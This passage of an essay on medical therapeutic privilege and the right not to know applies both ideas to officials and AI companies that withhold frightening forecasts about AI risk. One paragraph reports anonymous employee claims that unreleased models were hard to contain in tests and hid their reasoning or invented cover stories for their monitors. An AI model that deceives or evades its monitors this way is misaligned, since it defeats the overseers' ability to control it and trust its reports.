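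Finally, the doctor must have made a judgement about one patient she knows. In *AB v Leeds Teaching Hospitals*, parents sued because doctors had kept tissue from their dead children without telling them. The defendants argued that the truth would have distressed the parents and might have made them ill, but the judge rejected this because nobody seemed to have considered each family individually. Similarly, in *Barcai v Betwee*, a patient had not been told the risks of an antipsychotic drug, and Hawaii's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the doctor's testimony included no reasons specific to that patient. Anyone who withheld a frightening fact from a whole population would fail this condition.

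### Telling a teenager about psychosis

The best modern argument for the privilege comes from psychiatry. Psychiatrists use the term "at-risk mental state" for young people who have mild or occasional psychotic symptoms, such as suspicious thoughts or brief hallucinations, and a raised risk of developing a full psychosis. Zhang, McConnell and colleagues (2022), in *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis*, report that about 26% of people with this label develop psychosis within three years. The other 74% live with a frightening forecast that does not come true in that time.

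Telling young people that they are at risk of psychosis may also harm them. The psychiatrist Cheryl Corcoran worried that those who would never have become psychotic might be left feeling "fragile, damaged or a little bit sick". They might give up ambitions because they expected to become ill. They and their families might mistake a risk for a diagnosis, and other people might shun them. Some might take antipsychotic drugs they don't need. In studies from North America and Australia, about a quarter of patients were already taking these drugs when they reached a specialist clinic. Reviews have not found strong evidence for any preventive treatment, so the warning may bring patients little practical benefit.

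This argument is better than Percival's because it depends on a specific way that information does damage, and because it concerns young people, who have decades in which to be affected. A doctor could also describe the symptoms and offer help with them without using the label.

But the evidence on patients suggests otherwise. In one survey that Zhang and colleagues describe, every patient and caregiver wanted some information about the risk at some point, and 57% of patients wanted it as early as possible. In another study, patients reported less negative emotion after hearing their status than before. In a third, patients associated stigma more with their symptoms than with the label. This makes sense because these patients had already noticed that something was wrong, and a name for it can be a relief. But all of them had reached a clinic, so the findings may not hold for people who feel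 well.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that doctors should disclose the label in the vast majority of cases. They allow partial disclosure when the balance of harm and benefit is very uncertain, but they show how it can backfire. Another team had suggested telling patients that their experiences might reflect a "thought disorder", without mentioning psychosis. A patient who looked up the term would find that it is a defining feature of psychosis, and would be frightened anyway and lose trust in the doctor.

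### Why critics would abolish it

Doctors are poor judges of which patients the truth will hurt. Zhang and colleagues point out that doctors in 1961 expected cancer patients to suffer profound psychological damage, but researchers found no evidence for this. That slightly understates the danger, given the suicides in the Swedish registers. These figures don't help a doctor decide about one patient, though. Even if she could identify patients whose risk of suicide in the first week was a hundred times the average of one in 21,000, she would have to deceive about 210 of them to prevent one suicide that week, assuming that silence would prevent it.

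Doctors also have a personal reason to withhold the truth, because they dread these conversations, as the last two sections described. A doctor who is afraid of a patient's tears can easily come to believe that the patient is too fragile to hear the news. Nobody is well placed to correct the doctor, since the patient doesn't know there is anything to dispute and a family that asked for secrecy has no reason to complain. If the patient does well, the doctor may conclude that withholding the news helped.

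Cave adds that no other profession has such a privilege. A barrister can't hide the risk of losing a case because the client might have a breakdown, and a professor can't withhold a disastrous mark from a student with a medical condition. But she mainly argues that the privilege is unnecessary. If a patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment, the law of necessity allows the doctor to act. If patients don't want details, they can decline them. If an illness prevents someone from weighing the information, the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales allows the doctor to act in their best interests. Cave thinks the Act might have covered Mrs Battersby, because her psychosis may have left her unable to weigh the risk to her eyesight against her need for the drug.

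Declaring a patient incapable is a drastic step if the only aim is to hide one fact. Cave replies that capacity applies to one decision at a time, so Mrs Battersby could have gone on making other decisions and taken as much part in this one as possible. Doctors could still withhold information under this approach, but they would have to meet a legal test first, and the family could take a dispute to a specialist court while the patient was still under treatment. That seems better than leaving the question to a lawsuit years later.

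None of these rules is adequate for a small group of patients. A man with a dangerous heart condition, for example, might be able to decide for himself, but the shock of a warning might set off a heart attack. It is hard to tell how many such patients exist or whether doctors can recognise them. If the patient is not in immediate danger, the doctor can usually reduce the risk by preparing him for the news and keeping him under observation while she tells him.

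### Waiting, pacing and choosing words

Doctors who oppose therapeutic privilege still don't have to say everything at once. Suppose Ruth's doctor tells her that the cancer has spread, and waits until Thursday to discuss how long she may live. This isn't therapeutic privilege, because he has told her there is more to talk about, he will answer if she asks sooner, and they will have the conversation before she chooses a treatment. The American Medical Association also allows doctors to convey information over time, and asks for a definite plan so that a delay does not become permanent. If Ruth's doctor kept postponing the conversation, he would be withholding her prognosis.

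Patients often prefer to learn bad news gradually. *Defining diagnostic disclosure in the acute care setting* (Pitcher, Massimo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 publications, mostly studies of hospital patients, and found that patients liked doctors to lead up to a diagnosis and that some needed to hear it more than once. But the review counts a diagnosis as fully disclosed only when the doctor has both named and explained it. For example, some patients with chronic kidney disease could say only that they had "kidney problems". Such patients have heard something true, but may not know enough to look after themselves.

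A doctor's words can also cause physical symptoms. A nocebo effect, the reverse of the placebo effect, is harm that people suffer because they expect it. In 2007 Nicola Mondaini and colleagues published a trial of 120 men taking finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate. They told half of the men that the drug might cause sexual problems, and about 44% of those men later reported them, compared with 15% of the others. The gap is large, though part of it could be because men who have heard of a side effect may be more likely to notice and mention it.

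Although disclosure itself causes this harm, few people would call it serious in the sense that the courts require for the privilege, and most men would want to know about the risk before taking the drug. The doctor can mention the risk and add that most men have no such trouble, and that expecting trouble can bring it on. She can also ask whether the patient wants to hear about every minor side effect or only the important ones.

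Doctors can sometimes use gentler wording without depriving the patient of anything. In 2010 Dirk Varelmann and colleagues in Boston studied 140 women about to have a local anaesthetic injection before an epidural or spinal block. They told some of the women that it would feel like a big bee sting and would be the worst part, and told the others that it would numb the area and make them comfortable. The first group typically rated the pain at 5 out of 10 and the second at 3. Both descriptions were true, and the women didn't need to hear the harsher one to make a decision.

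A doctor who reassures a patient is withholding the truth if the patient comes away with a wrong idea of the risk. If the finasteride patient hears so much about the men who had no side effects that he thinks he can't get them, the doctor has misled him with true statements, as Lady Russell misled her daughter.

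## May officials or companies keep frightening forecasts from the public?

Therapeutic privilege applies to one doctor treating one patient. Officials who play down a danger to a whole population sometimes justify this in much the same way, by saying the truth would hurt the people who heard it. An AI company with an alarming forecast could make the same argument.

### The case for silence

Suppose a government adviser wants to suppress a forecast that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. Her best argument is that rare harms add up in a large audience. If one in a million people who heard the forecast killed themselves because of it, telling a hundred million people would cause a hundred deaths.

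One suicide can also lead to others. The actor Robin Williams killed himself in August 2014, and David Fink and colleagues estimated that about 1,800 more Americans than expected died by suicide before the end of that year, a rise of nearly 10%. If newspapers heavily covered the suicide of someone in despair over AI, vulnerable readers might copy it.

Many more people might give up. Students who expect to be dead by thirty have little reason to finish a degree, and voters who think catastrophe is certain have no reason to support measures against it. The adviser may also fear panic. Finally, she can argue that silence harms a member of the public less than it harms a patient. Ruth needs her prognosis to choose a treatment, but most people can do very little about AI, so they resemble the injured child whose doctor says the parents are fine.

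Under journalists' guidelines on suicide, reporters should leave out the method, avoid glamorising the death and say where to find help, but they still report the death. A warning about AI can follow similar rules. Withholding a forecast to prevent fatalism does little good, because people who have never heard of a danger do no more about it than people who have despaired. Unlike the child's doctor, the adviser also has no plan to tell the truth later. And citizens who are warned can together elect a government that will act, which none of them can do alone.

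### Do people panic?

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001), a review by a sociologist who spent his career studying disasters, distinguishes two meanings of the word "panic". Some people use it for extreme and groundless fear. Others use it for headlong flight in which people abandon even the strongest social rules, such as parents leaving small children behind. Quarantelli concludes that such flight is very rare, usually involves a handful of people and is soon over.

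The 1938 American radio play about an invasion from Mars is often cited as evidence that frightening news causes panic. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience believed it at all, even on the figures of the study that made the panic famous, and that the study's stories of people fleeing came from newspapers. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear plant accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

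Both broadcasts were fiction, and most listeners knew it, so they can't show how people behave when they believe a warning. Norris Johnson's research is more useful. He studied a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11, and found that most of the people involved cooperated and behaved sensibly. This weakens Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of the burning schoolhouse, although Holmes was thinking of children on a staircase.

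Disaster researchers have also noticed that people flee in panic only if they see some hope of escape. Miners trapped underground and sailors in a sunken submarine don't panic in this way. A forecast of human extinction leaves people nowhere to flee, so it is unlikely to cause a stampede. Despair is more plausible, and the research on panicked flight doesn't rule it out.

Quarantelli's review leaves out financial panics, which are the adviser's best example. Savers and investors each have a reason to withdraw their money or sell their shares before others do, so regulators who are about to close a failing bank often say nothing until the weekend. But their silence lasts a few days and ends with an announcement. This practice might justify withholding a market-moving fact about one AI company until the stock exchange closes, but not keeping a ten-year forecast secret.

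Despite decades of such research, officials still believed that the public would panic, according to *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003). In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, with examples from the American anthrax attacks of 2001. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", so it can't show how often officials behave this way. Doctors who dread a patient's tears can similarly misjudge how the patient will handle bad news.

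### Covid and L'Aquila

In early February 2020, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on tape that the new coronavirus could spread through the air and was deadlier than flu. Michigan Public (2020) reports that on 10 February he told supporters the virus would in theory miraculously go away by April. On 26 February he told a White House briefing that it was "just like a flu". Axios' *Trump told Bob Woodward he intentionally played down coronavirus threat* (2020) reports that he told Woodward on 19 March that he liked "playing it down" because he did not want to create a panic.

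Woodward published all this in September, by which time the virus had killed nearly 190,000 Americans. Nobody can say how many of them a franker president would have saved, since many people also died in countries whose leaders gave blunt warnings. But with this information in February, people could have avoided crowds and hospitals could have ordered supplies. Trump not only withheld information but also told the public something he had contradicted in private. Even a doctor who relies on therapeutic privilege may not deceive a patient who asks.

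In the second case, scientists could not have given a confident warning. Small tremors had worried people in the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a laboratory technician had alarmed them further by predicting earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March 2009 the government's expert commission on major risks met there. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told the public there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving the pressure, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. Seismologists don't accept that theory. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives said the reassurance had persuaded many victims to stay indoors that night.

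In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Physics World, the trial judge accused them of taking part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the agency. Scientists elsewhere protested that the court had misunderstood how experts estimate the chance of an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, holding him responsible for 13 deaths and clearing him over 16 others. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

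The courts upheld only the conviction of the man who had told people there was no danger. He could have calmed them honestly by saying that nobody can predict earthquakes, that a large one was still unlikely, and that anyone in an old stone building might prefer to sleep elsewhere for a while. An AI company that wants to correct an overconfident forecast of doom can likewise explain why the forecast is too certain without claiming that everything is under control.

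### The doctor's conditions, applied to a population

A narrow privilege to withhold information first requires serious harm to a particular patient, which rules out a government or company that doesn't know its audience individually. When Ruth's doctor decides whether to tell her, the harms of telling and of silence both fall on Ruth. The adviser, however, would keep a hundred million people ignorant to protect perhaps a hundred others she can't identify. Governments do trade one group's interests against another's, as when they set speed limits, but they normally do it in public.

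The second condition is an outside check, such as a written reason that a colleague or court can read. Governments can meet this condition, for example by having an adviser explain her reasons to a judge or to a legislative committee in closed session. A company that keeps its own forecasts secret usually doesn't have to justify that decision to anyone outside.

Both could also meet the third condition, which is to answer truthfully when asked. Trump did not. But nobody can ask about an AI model that a company hasn't announced.

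The last condition is that whoever stays silent should gain nothing by it. Trump may have sincerely wanted to avoid panic, but he was also facing re-election, as The Washington Times (2020) noted, and the public couldn't tell which motive drove him. An AI company also has a reason to stay silent, since it has customers and investors to reassure. But it may gain from hype too, so outsiders can't take its warnings at face value either.

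A frank forecast is also likely to produce opposition, which gives companies and governments a reason to stay silent. The judges in *Canterbury* ruled out that reason for doctors. A company that hid its estimate because voters might demand a ban would be acting like Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician, who did not mention a risk because she expected patients who knew of it to ask for caesareans.

### Bok's publicity test

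Sissela Bok, well known for her case against lying to patients, argues in *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life* (2006) that an official who fails to reveal what citizens have every right to know deceives them as much as a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis deceives a patient. Under her publicity test, anyone tempted to lie for a good purpose first looks for a truthful alternative, then weighs the moral arguments on each side, and finally asks how a reasonable public would respond.

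The last step is needed because liars and the people they deceive judge lies differently. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that someone planning a lie easily finds good reasons for it, while the victim almost never agrees. The would-be liar should therefore go beyond private reflection and consult friends and colleagues, then people whose outlook and loyalties differ from their own.

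The adviser would probably fail at the first step, because she could publish the forecast along with its uncertainties, the government's plans and a crisis line number. At the second step she would have to count harms that Bok says liars usually overlook: the damage to their own character and reputation, to their profession, and to trust in general. Bok's example is the 1918 influenza epidemic. President Woodrow Wilson, preoccupied with the war, took almost no public notice of it, and newspapers, afraid of wartime censorship laws, kept their coverage cheerful while their readers were dying. People stopped believing official statements, and Bok thinks that free criticism might have saved thousands of lives.

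One objection to the test is that the adviser can't ask the public about her secret without giving it away. Fullinwider admits that people often have to imagine what others would say, which brings back the bias the test is meant to remove. But officials can ask about a policy before they have anything to hide. A government could ask citizens today whether they would want to hear an official forecast of catastrophe, much as a doctor ordering a scan can ask how much the patient wants to know.

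Another objection is that publicity would defeat some good plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date but isn't unjust for that reason. The usual reply is to test the general rule instead of the particular plan. Everyone can know and accept that police keep the dates of raids secret. But if people knew of a rule allowing officials to lie about mortal danger whenever they fear panic, they would stop believing official reassurances.

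The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have said this is why the rule should stay secret. He judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness, and thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. He added that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly quiet. Bernard Williams mocked the idea as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. Hooker (2010) replies to them in *Publicity in morality*, defending the view that moral rules must be fit for everyone to know and accept.

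Even if Sidgwick is right, his argument gives the adviser little support, because it works only if she has judged the harm correctly and the secret holds. Trump confided in a reporter who was recording him, and the forecasts about AI are already public.

### Dangerous details

Companies may withhold technical detail for a different reason: to prevent others from using it to cause harm. A company that discovers its model can design a pathogen should not publish the design, because a reader might make the pathogen. This is not paternalistic, unlike therapeutic privilege, which protects patients from hearing the information themselves, and it applies whether or not the information would upset anyone.

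In 2011, after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key parts of the methods. The board did not object to people learning that such a virus was possible. It changed its advice the next year after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them.

AI developers can observe the same distinction. The public needs to know that a model can help make a weapon, roughly how much it helps and how well the safeguards work, and developers can disclose all this without giving the instructions. The boundary is sometimes hard to draw, since learning that something is possible may encourage others to try it. But a forecast that AI may kill everyone contains no instructions, so a company that withheld it on these grounds would be misusing a legitimate reason for secrecy.

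### The duty to warn

Medicine also recognises a duty to warn people in danger. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

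Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or ought to realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim or telling the police. Psychiatrists had objected that they can't reliably predict violence. The majority accepted that some warnings would prove unnecessary, but thought this was justified by the lives that other warnings would save.

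The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The judges found no duty to warn, because the threat identified no particular victim and they doubted that a general warning to the neighbourhood would have made anyone safer. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability for failing to warn to cases where a patient had seriously threatened a reasonably identifiable victim. Courts in some other states have refused to impose the duty at all.

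*Thompson* makes it harder to apply *Tarasoff* to AI, because extinction threatens everybody and no household can protect itself. But a developer can warn governments, which are able to act, just as the psychologist in *Tarasoff* warned the police. The developer's duty is also stronger than the therapist's, because the developer built the model, can stop training it, and doesn't owe it the confidentiality that a therapist promises a patient.

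### What AI developers must disclose

California and New York have turned part of this duty into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers may remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe the kind of material removed and why.

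SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This goes further than Gisborne's rule that a doctor may say little as long as it is true, because the law also covers true statements that mislead. A Californian developer that repeated De Bernardinis's "no danger" without grounds could face a fine of up to $1 million.

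New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Neither law requires a company to publish its leaders' estimates of the chance of extinction. An executive who privately estimates that chance at 20% could comply with both laws without disclosing the estimate.

### Unreleased models and an unpublished framework

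The public learns least under these laws about models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires the developer to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, and the state's public records law doesn't cover those summaries. The office can use them to check on the developer, but the public has to trust that it does.

Newspaper readers learned something about these models anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff at several companies feared that executives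 would choose profits over safety.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most employees think. But in the replies that Mills prints, the companies don't deny the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. These answers are franker than those the people of L'Aquila received, but they leave out what the tests found, which a patient in the same position would ask about next.

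The US government has released even less about its own plans. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but would not disclose the contents. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release their products. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

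The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The framework itself is seven pages long, and most of the rest are messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The officials said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of legal advice.

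The officials did not claim that the public would panic, so their reasons deserve the same scrutiny as reasons for withholding dangerous details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that an authority may sometimes refuse even to explain a refusal, provided that the permitted grounds are public and there are checks on their use. The Freedom of Information Act meets that standard, since it lists its exemptions and lets a judge review their use. It is less clear that the officials have applied the Act properly. A list of customers may well be confidential, and so may the questions that testers put to a model, but it is hard to believe that seven pages of rules contain no sentence that is safe to print. Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework would stop the release of the models that worry Mills's sources.

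## Do people have a right not to know?

A doctor who claims therapeutic privilege, or an official who withholds a forecast, decides what other people may hear. But some people would rather not hear the truth even when it is offered. Medicine recognises this refusal as a right and treats it very differently from a doctor's decision to withhold information.

### How a patient refuses information

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, contains the best-known version of the right not to know. Article 10 entitles people to any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". The treaty binds only countries that have ratified it, and the United Kingdom and Germany have not. American courts have adopted a similar rule. In *Cobbs v Grant* (1972),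 California's Supreme Court held that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them.

A patient must still consent to treatment, and consent normally depends on knowing what the treatment is for. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty gives the example of a man whose consent to the removal of a cyst is valid even though he doesn't want to know what kind of cyst it is. Presumably he still has to know that a surgeon will remove something and that he could ask what it was. Britain's General Medical Council takes a similar line. Björk and Hirsch report that when patients want the doctor to decide for them, it tells doctors to explain that the patient still needs to understand some basic information.

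National laws can limit the right not to know. The Council of Europe gives the examples of people who could protect themselves from a disease only if they knew they were predisposed to it, and people with an infection they might pass on. The right is therefore strongest when the information would help neither the patient nor anyone else.

A doctor can't assume that a patient wants to use the right not to know. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed in 1993 that doctors offer the truth and let each patient decide how much to hear, and the Invitation step of SPIKES works the same way.

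### A test that most people decline

Huntington's disease is the usual test case, because doctors can predict it decades ahead but can't prevent it. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Symptoms usually begin in middle age and worsen over 10 to 25 years until death. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show who carries the gene. No approved treatment slows the disease, although HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* (2026) reports that American regulators plan to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve a first candidate.

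Researchers expected many people at risk to want the test, if only to end the uncertainty. Most did not. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4% of adults with a 50% risk had taken one. They also collected estimates from elsewhere:

| Place | Period | Estimated uptake | Allows for people who became at risk during the period |
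|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 1997–2007 | 44.7% | No |
| Netherlands | 1987–1997 | 24% | No |
| Canada | 1987–2000 | 18% | No |
| United Kingdom | 1994–2014 | 17.4% | Yes |
| Victoria, Australia | 1996–2003 | 15.4% | Yes |
| Northern Ireland | 1990–2009 | 12–15% | Yes |
| Greece | 1995–2008 | 8.6% | No |
| France | 1993–1999 | 5% | No |

Only the three figures marked "yes" are really comparable, and they are close together. The Slovenian team divided the number of tests by the number of people doctors had already identified as at risk, which makes uptake look higher than it was. The British figure also depends on how common the disease is. If the disease is rarer than Baig and colleagues assumed, uptake could be nearly 27%, but even then most people at risk have not taken the test.

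Not all untested people at risk of Huntington's disease have refused the test. Some don't know that a relative has the disease, and others can't easily travel to a clinic. The American study PHAROS gives a better idea of deliberate refusal. It followed 1,001 people who knew they were at risk and did not plan to be tested. They let researchers analyse their genes on the understanding that they would never hear the results. According to Physician's Weekly, 66% cited the lack of an effective treatment as a reason for declining, and 66% worried that they could not undo the knowledge. Only about 40% mentioned the length or burden of the testing process.

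People also decline testing to keep some hope. In *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease*, a study of people facing a similar test, a woman called Aileen said she was 70% or 80% convinced that she had the gene, and that the remaining doubt was keeping her from depression. Others worry about their relatives. A young person quoted in *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* was putting off the test because a bad result might "crush" their father and siblings.

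People who take the genetic test for Huntington's disease mostly want to reduce uncertainty. Among the 4,743 British people whose reasons the clinics recorded, 70.5% mentioned this and 57.7% wanted to plan for the future. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by a woman for whom not knowing had felt like "a dark rain cloud". She learned that she carried the gene, and although the clinic gave her poor support and out-of-date information, she was glad she had taken the test. She has brought forward her travel plans. She wrote that the test would not be right for everyone.

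The people who declined the test already knew that they had a 50% chance of a fatal disease, and they chose not to learn with near certainty whether they would develop it. Their choice doesn't show that most people would rather not hear a frightening forecast about AI. Hearing Hubinger's "more than 10%" is closer to learning that one's father has Huntington's, and relatives rarely get to choose whether to learn that. No test can settle the question about AI, so the choice that Huntington's clinics offer has no exact equivalent.

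### Can ignorance be an autonomous choice?

Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy can justify choosing ignorance. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno (2004) argues in *The Right Not to Know* that it can. He holds that old-fashioned paternalism was wrong because doctors took decisions away from patients. Respecting a patient's decision to decline a test result therefore respects their autonomy. The patient may also want to avoid psychological harm. But the patient must actually express the wish not to know, because a doctor who presumes it is again deciding for the patient. Doctors may also override the wish if silence would put someone else at serious risk.

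John Harris and Kirsty Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy*, reply that people can't govern their own lives while ignorant of the facts that matter most to those lives. Someone who doesn't know that she will probably fall ill at 45 can't plan her fifties rationally. Harris and Keywood deny that a wish for ignorance is a right, meaning a claim that overrides competing claims, but they don't want doctors to force results on people. They think free speech is a better candidate for such a right.

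Rosamond Rhodes (1998) goes further in *Genetic Links, Family Ties, and Social Bonds*, arguing that people who claim the right to direct their own lives take on a responsibility to find out what bears on their choices, especially when those choices affect others. A man at risk of Huntington's who wants children would have a duty to consider their interests, which he may not be able to do properly without knowing whether he could pass on the gene.

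There is evidence for the critics' claim that ignorance distorts decisions. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that untested people at risk of Huntington's disease made decisions about retirement and other matters as if they did not have it, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behaved differently. An earlier summary, NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), reports that untested people put their own chance of having the disease far below the true figure. Many of them have therefore persuaded themselves that they are probably fine instead of planning for a one in two risk.

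This is a problem for Andorno, who has to defend a choice whose consequences people seem to misjudge. But a counsellor could help someone plan for a 50% risk, for example by arranging insurance and savings, without revealing the test result. Few people get this help. In Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), Karen Anderson, who led the PHAROS analysis, said that clinicians have fewer conversations with people who decline the test than with people who seek it.

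The critics also underrate that a person who refuses a result can still learn it later but can't unlearn it afterwards. During PHAROS, 104 of the 1,001 participants changed their minds and took the test elsewhere, according to *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease*. When the decision affects nobody else, being able to decide later seems a good enough reason to side with Andorno. Harris and Keywood would not force the result on such a person either, so both sides would treat this patient the same way.

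### Relatives who share the gene

They disagree more when one person's ignorance affects another. Baig and colleagues counted 642 tests on people with a 25% risk, typically because a grandparent had the disease. If a granddaughter tests positive, her parent on that side must carry the gene too, even if the parent has refused the test for twenty years. The granddaughter has her own life to plan, so a clinic can't reasonably turn her away to respect her parent's wish not to know. It can discuss with her whether and how she will keep the result to herself.

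In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), the High Court in London considered the opposite problem, a patient who didn't want his relatives to know his diagnosis. ABC's father had killed her mother and was living in a secure hospital when doctors diagnosed him with Huntington's disease. He refused to let them tell his daughters, including ABC, who was pregnant at the time. A doctor told her by accident after her child was born, and she later tested positive for the gene. She sued, arguing that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

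Mrs Justice Yip held that the hospital had a duty to weigh ABC's interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality, partly because ABC had taken part in family therapy with him there. ABC still lost, because the judge found that responsible doctors could have decided not to tell her and was not persuaded that she would have had an abortion. The duty is narrow, requiring doctors to think seriously about a relative they already know but not to trace other relatives.

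Doctors who decide to warn a relative also have trouble asking first whether she wants to know. They can't ask ABC whether she wants to know that her father has Huntington's without telling her. They could write that they have some information about her family's health and offer an appointment, but such a letter is itself frightening. Andorno's condition that people must express a wish not to know works only if they already know roughly what they are refusing.

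### Families who ask for silence

Suppose a son asks a doctor not to tell his mother that she has cancer. The right not to know belongs to the mother, so her son can't use it for her, even if he is right that she would not want to hear the diagnosis. The doctor can ask the mother whether she would like to hear the results herself or have the doctor discuss them with her son. If she chooses her son, the doctor can ethically follow the family's wishes.

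A patient's background is a poor guide to whether they want to know, and asking them takes a minute. In a 1995 JAMA study of ethnicity, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles. They found that 87% of the European-Americans, 88% of the African-Americans, 65% of the Mexican-Americans and 47% of the Korean-Americans thought a patient should hear a diagnosis of cancer that had spread. A doctor who hid that diagnosis from every Korean-American patient would have gone against the views of nearly half of them.

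Customs have also changed quickly. At one Japanese general hospital, Horikawa and colleagues found that the share of cancer patients whose doctors had told them the diagnosis rose from about 27% in 1993 to 71% in 1998. Japan's National Cancer Center later put the figure for 2016 at about 94% in the hospitals it monitored. The reasons Japanese doctors stayed silent in 1990 were therefore not permanent features of Japanese culture.

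Italy changed more slowly. In a survey that Luigi Grassi and colleagues published in 2000, about 45% of 675 doctors thought patients should always hear their diagnosis, but only 25% said they always told them. The 2026 study of young doctors in China found that many still go along with families who ask for silence. But Jiang and colleagues reported in 2007 that 61% of Chinese cancer patients thought people should hear about a terminal illness, compared with 34% of family members. Relatives who ask for silence may sincerely believe they are speaking for the patient, but they are often wrong.

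### Avoiding news about AI

Article 10 covers information about a person's own health. A forecast that AI may kill everyone is as much about everyone else as about the person who hears it. When Ruth asks her doctor not to tell her how long she has, his silence leaves only Ruth uninformed. If newspapers kept quiet to spare readers who would rather not hear about extinction, readers who wanted to know would be uninformed too. A right not to know can therefore let citizens avoid the news, but it can't let them demand that nobody publish it.

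A version of Rhodes's argument applies to them too. Voters help decide whether governments restrict AI, and their choices affect people who have no say, including children. The Council of Europe took a similar view of medicine. Its treaty that lets patients refuse their own results also requires governments, in Article 28, to ensure public discussion of the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine.

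But the duty to be informed has limits. One voter's ignorance changes almost nothing, and people leave decisions about pensions and bridges to others they trust. A citizen needs to know that many researchers take the danger seriously, that others dispute it, and what the candidates propose to do. She doesn't need to read a new estimate every evening of her chance of dying. The harm comes when so many people turn away that politicians can ignore the subject.

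In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences in dozens of countries, 40% said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Many said the news damaged their mood. But people can't decline the first warning about AI risk, because they have to hear roughly what it is before they can refuse it.

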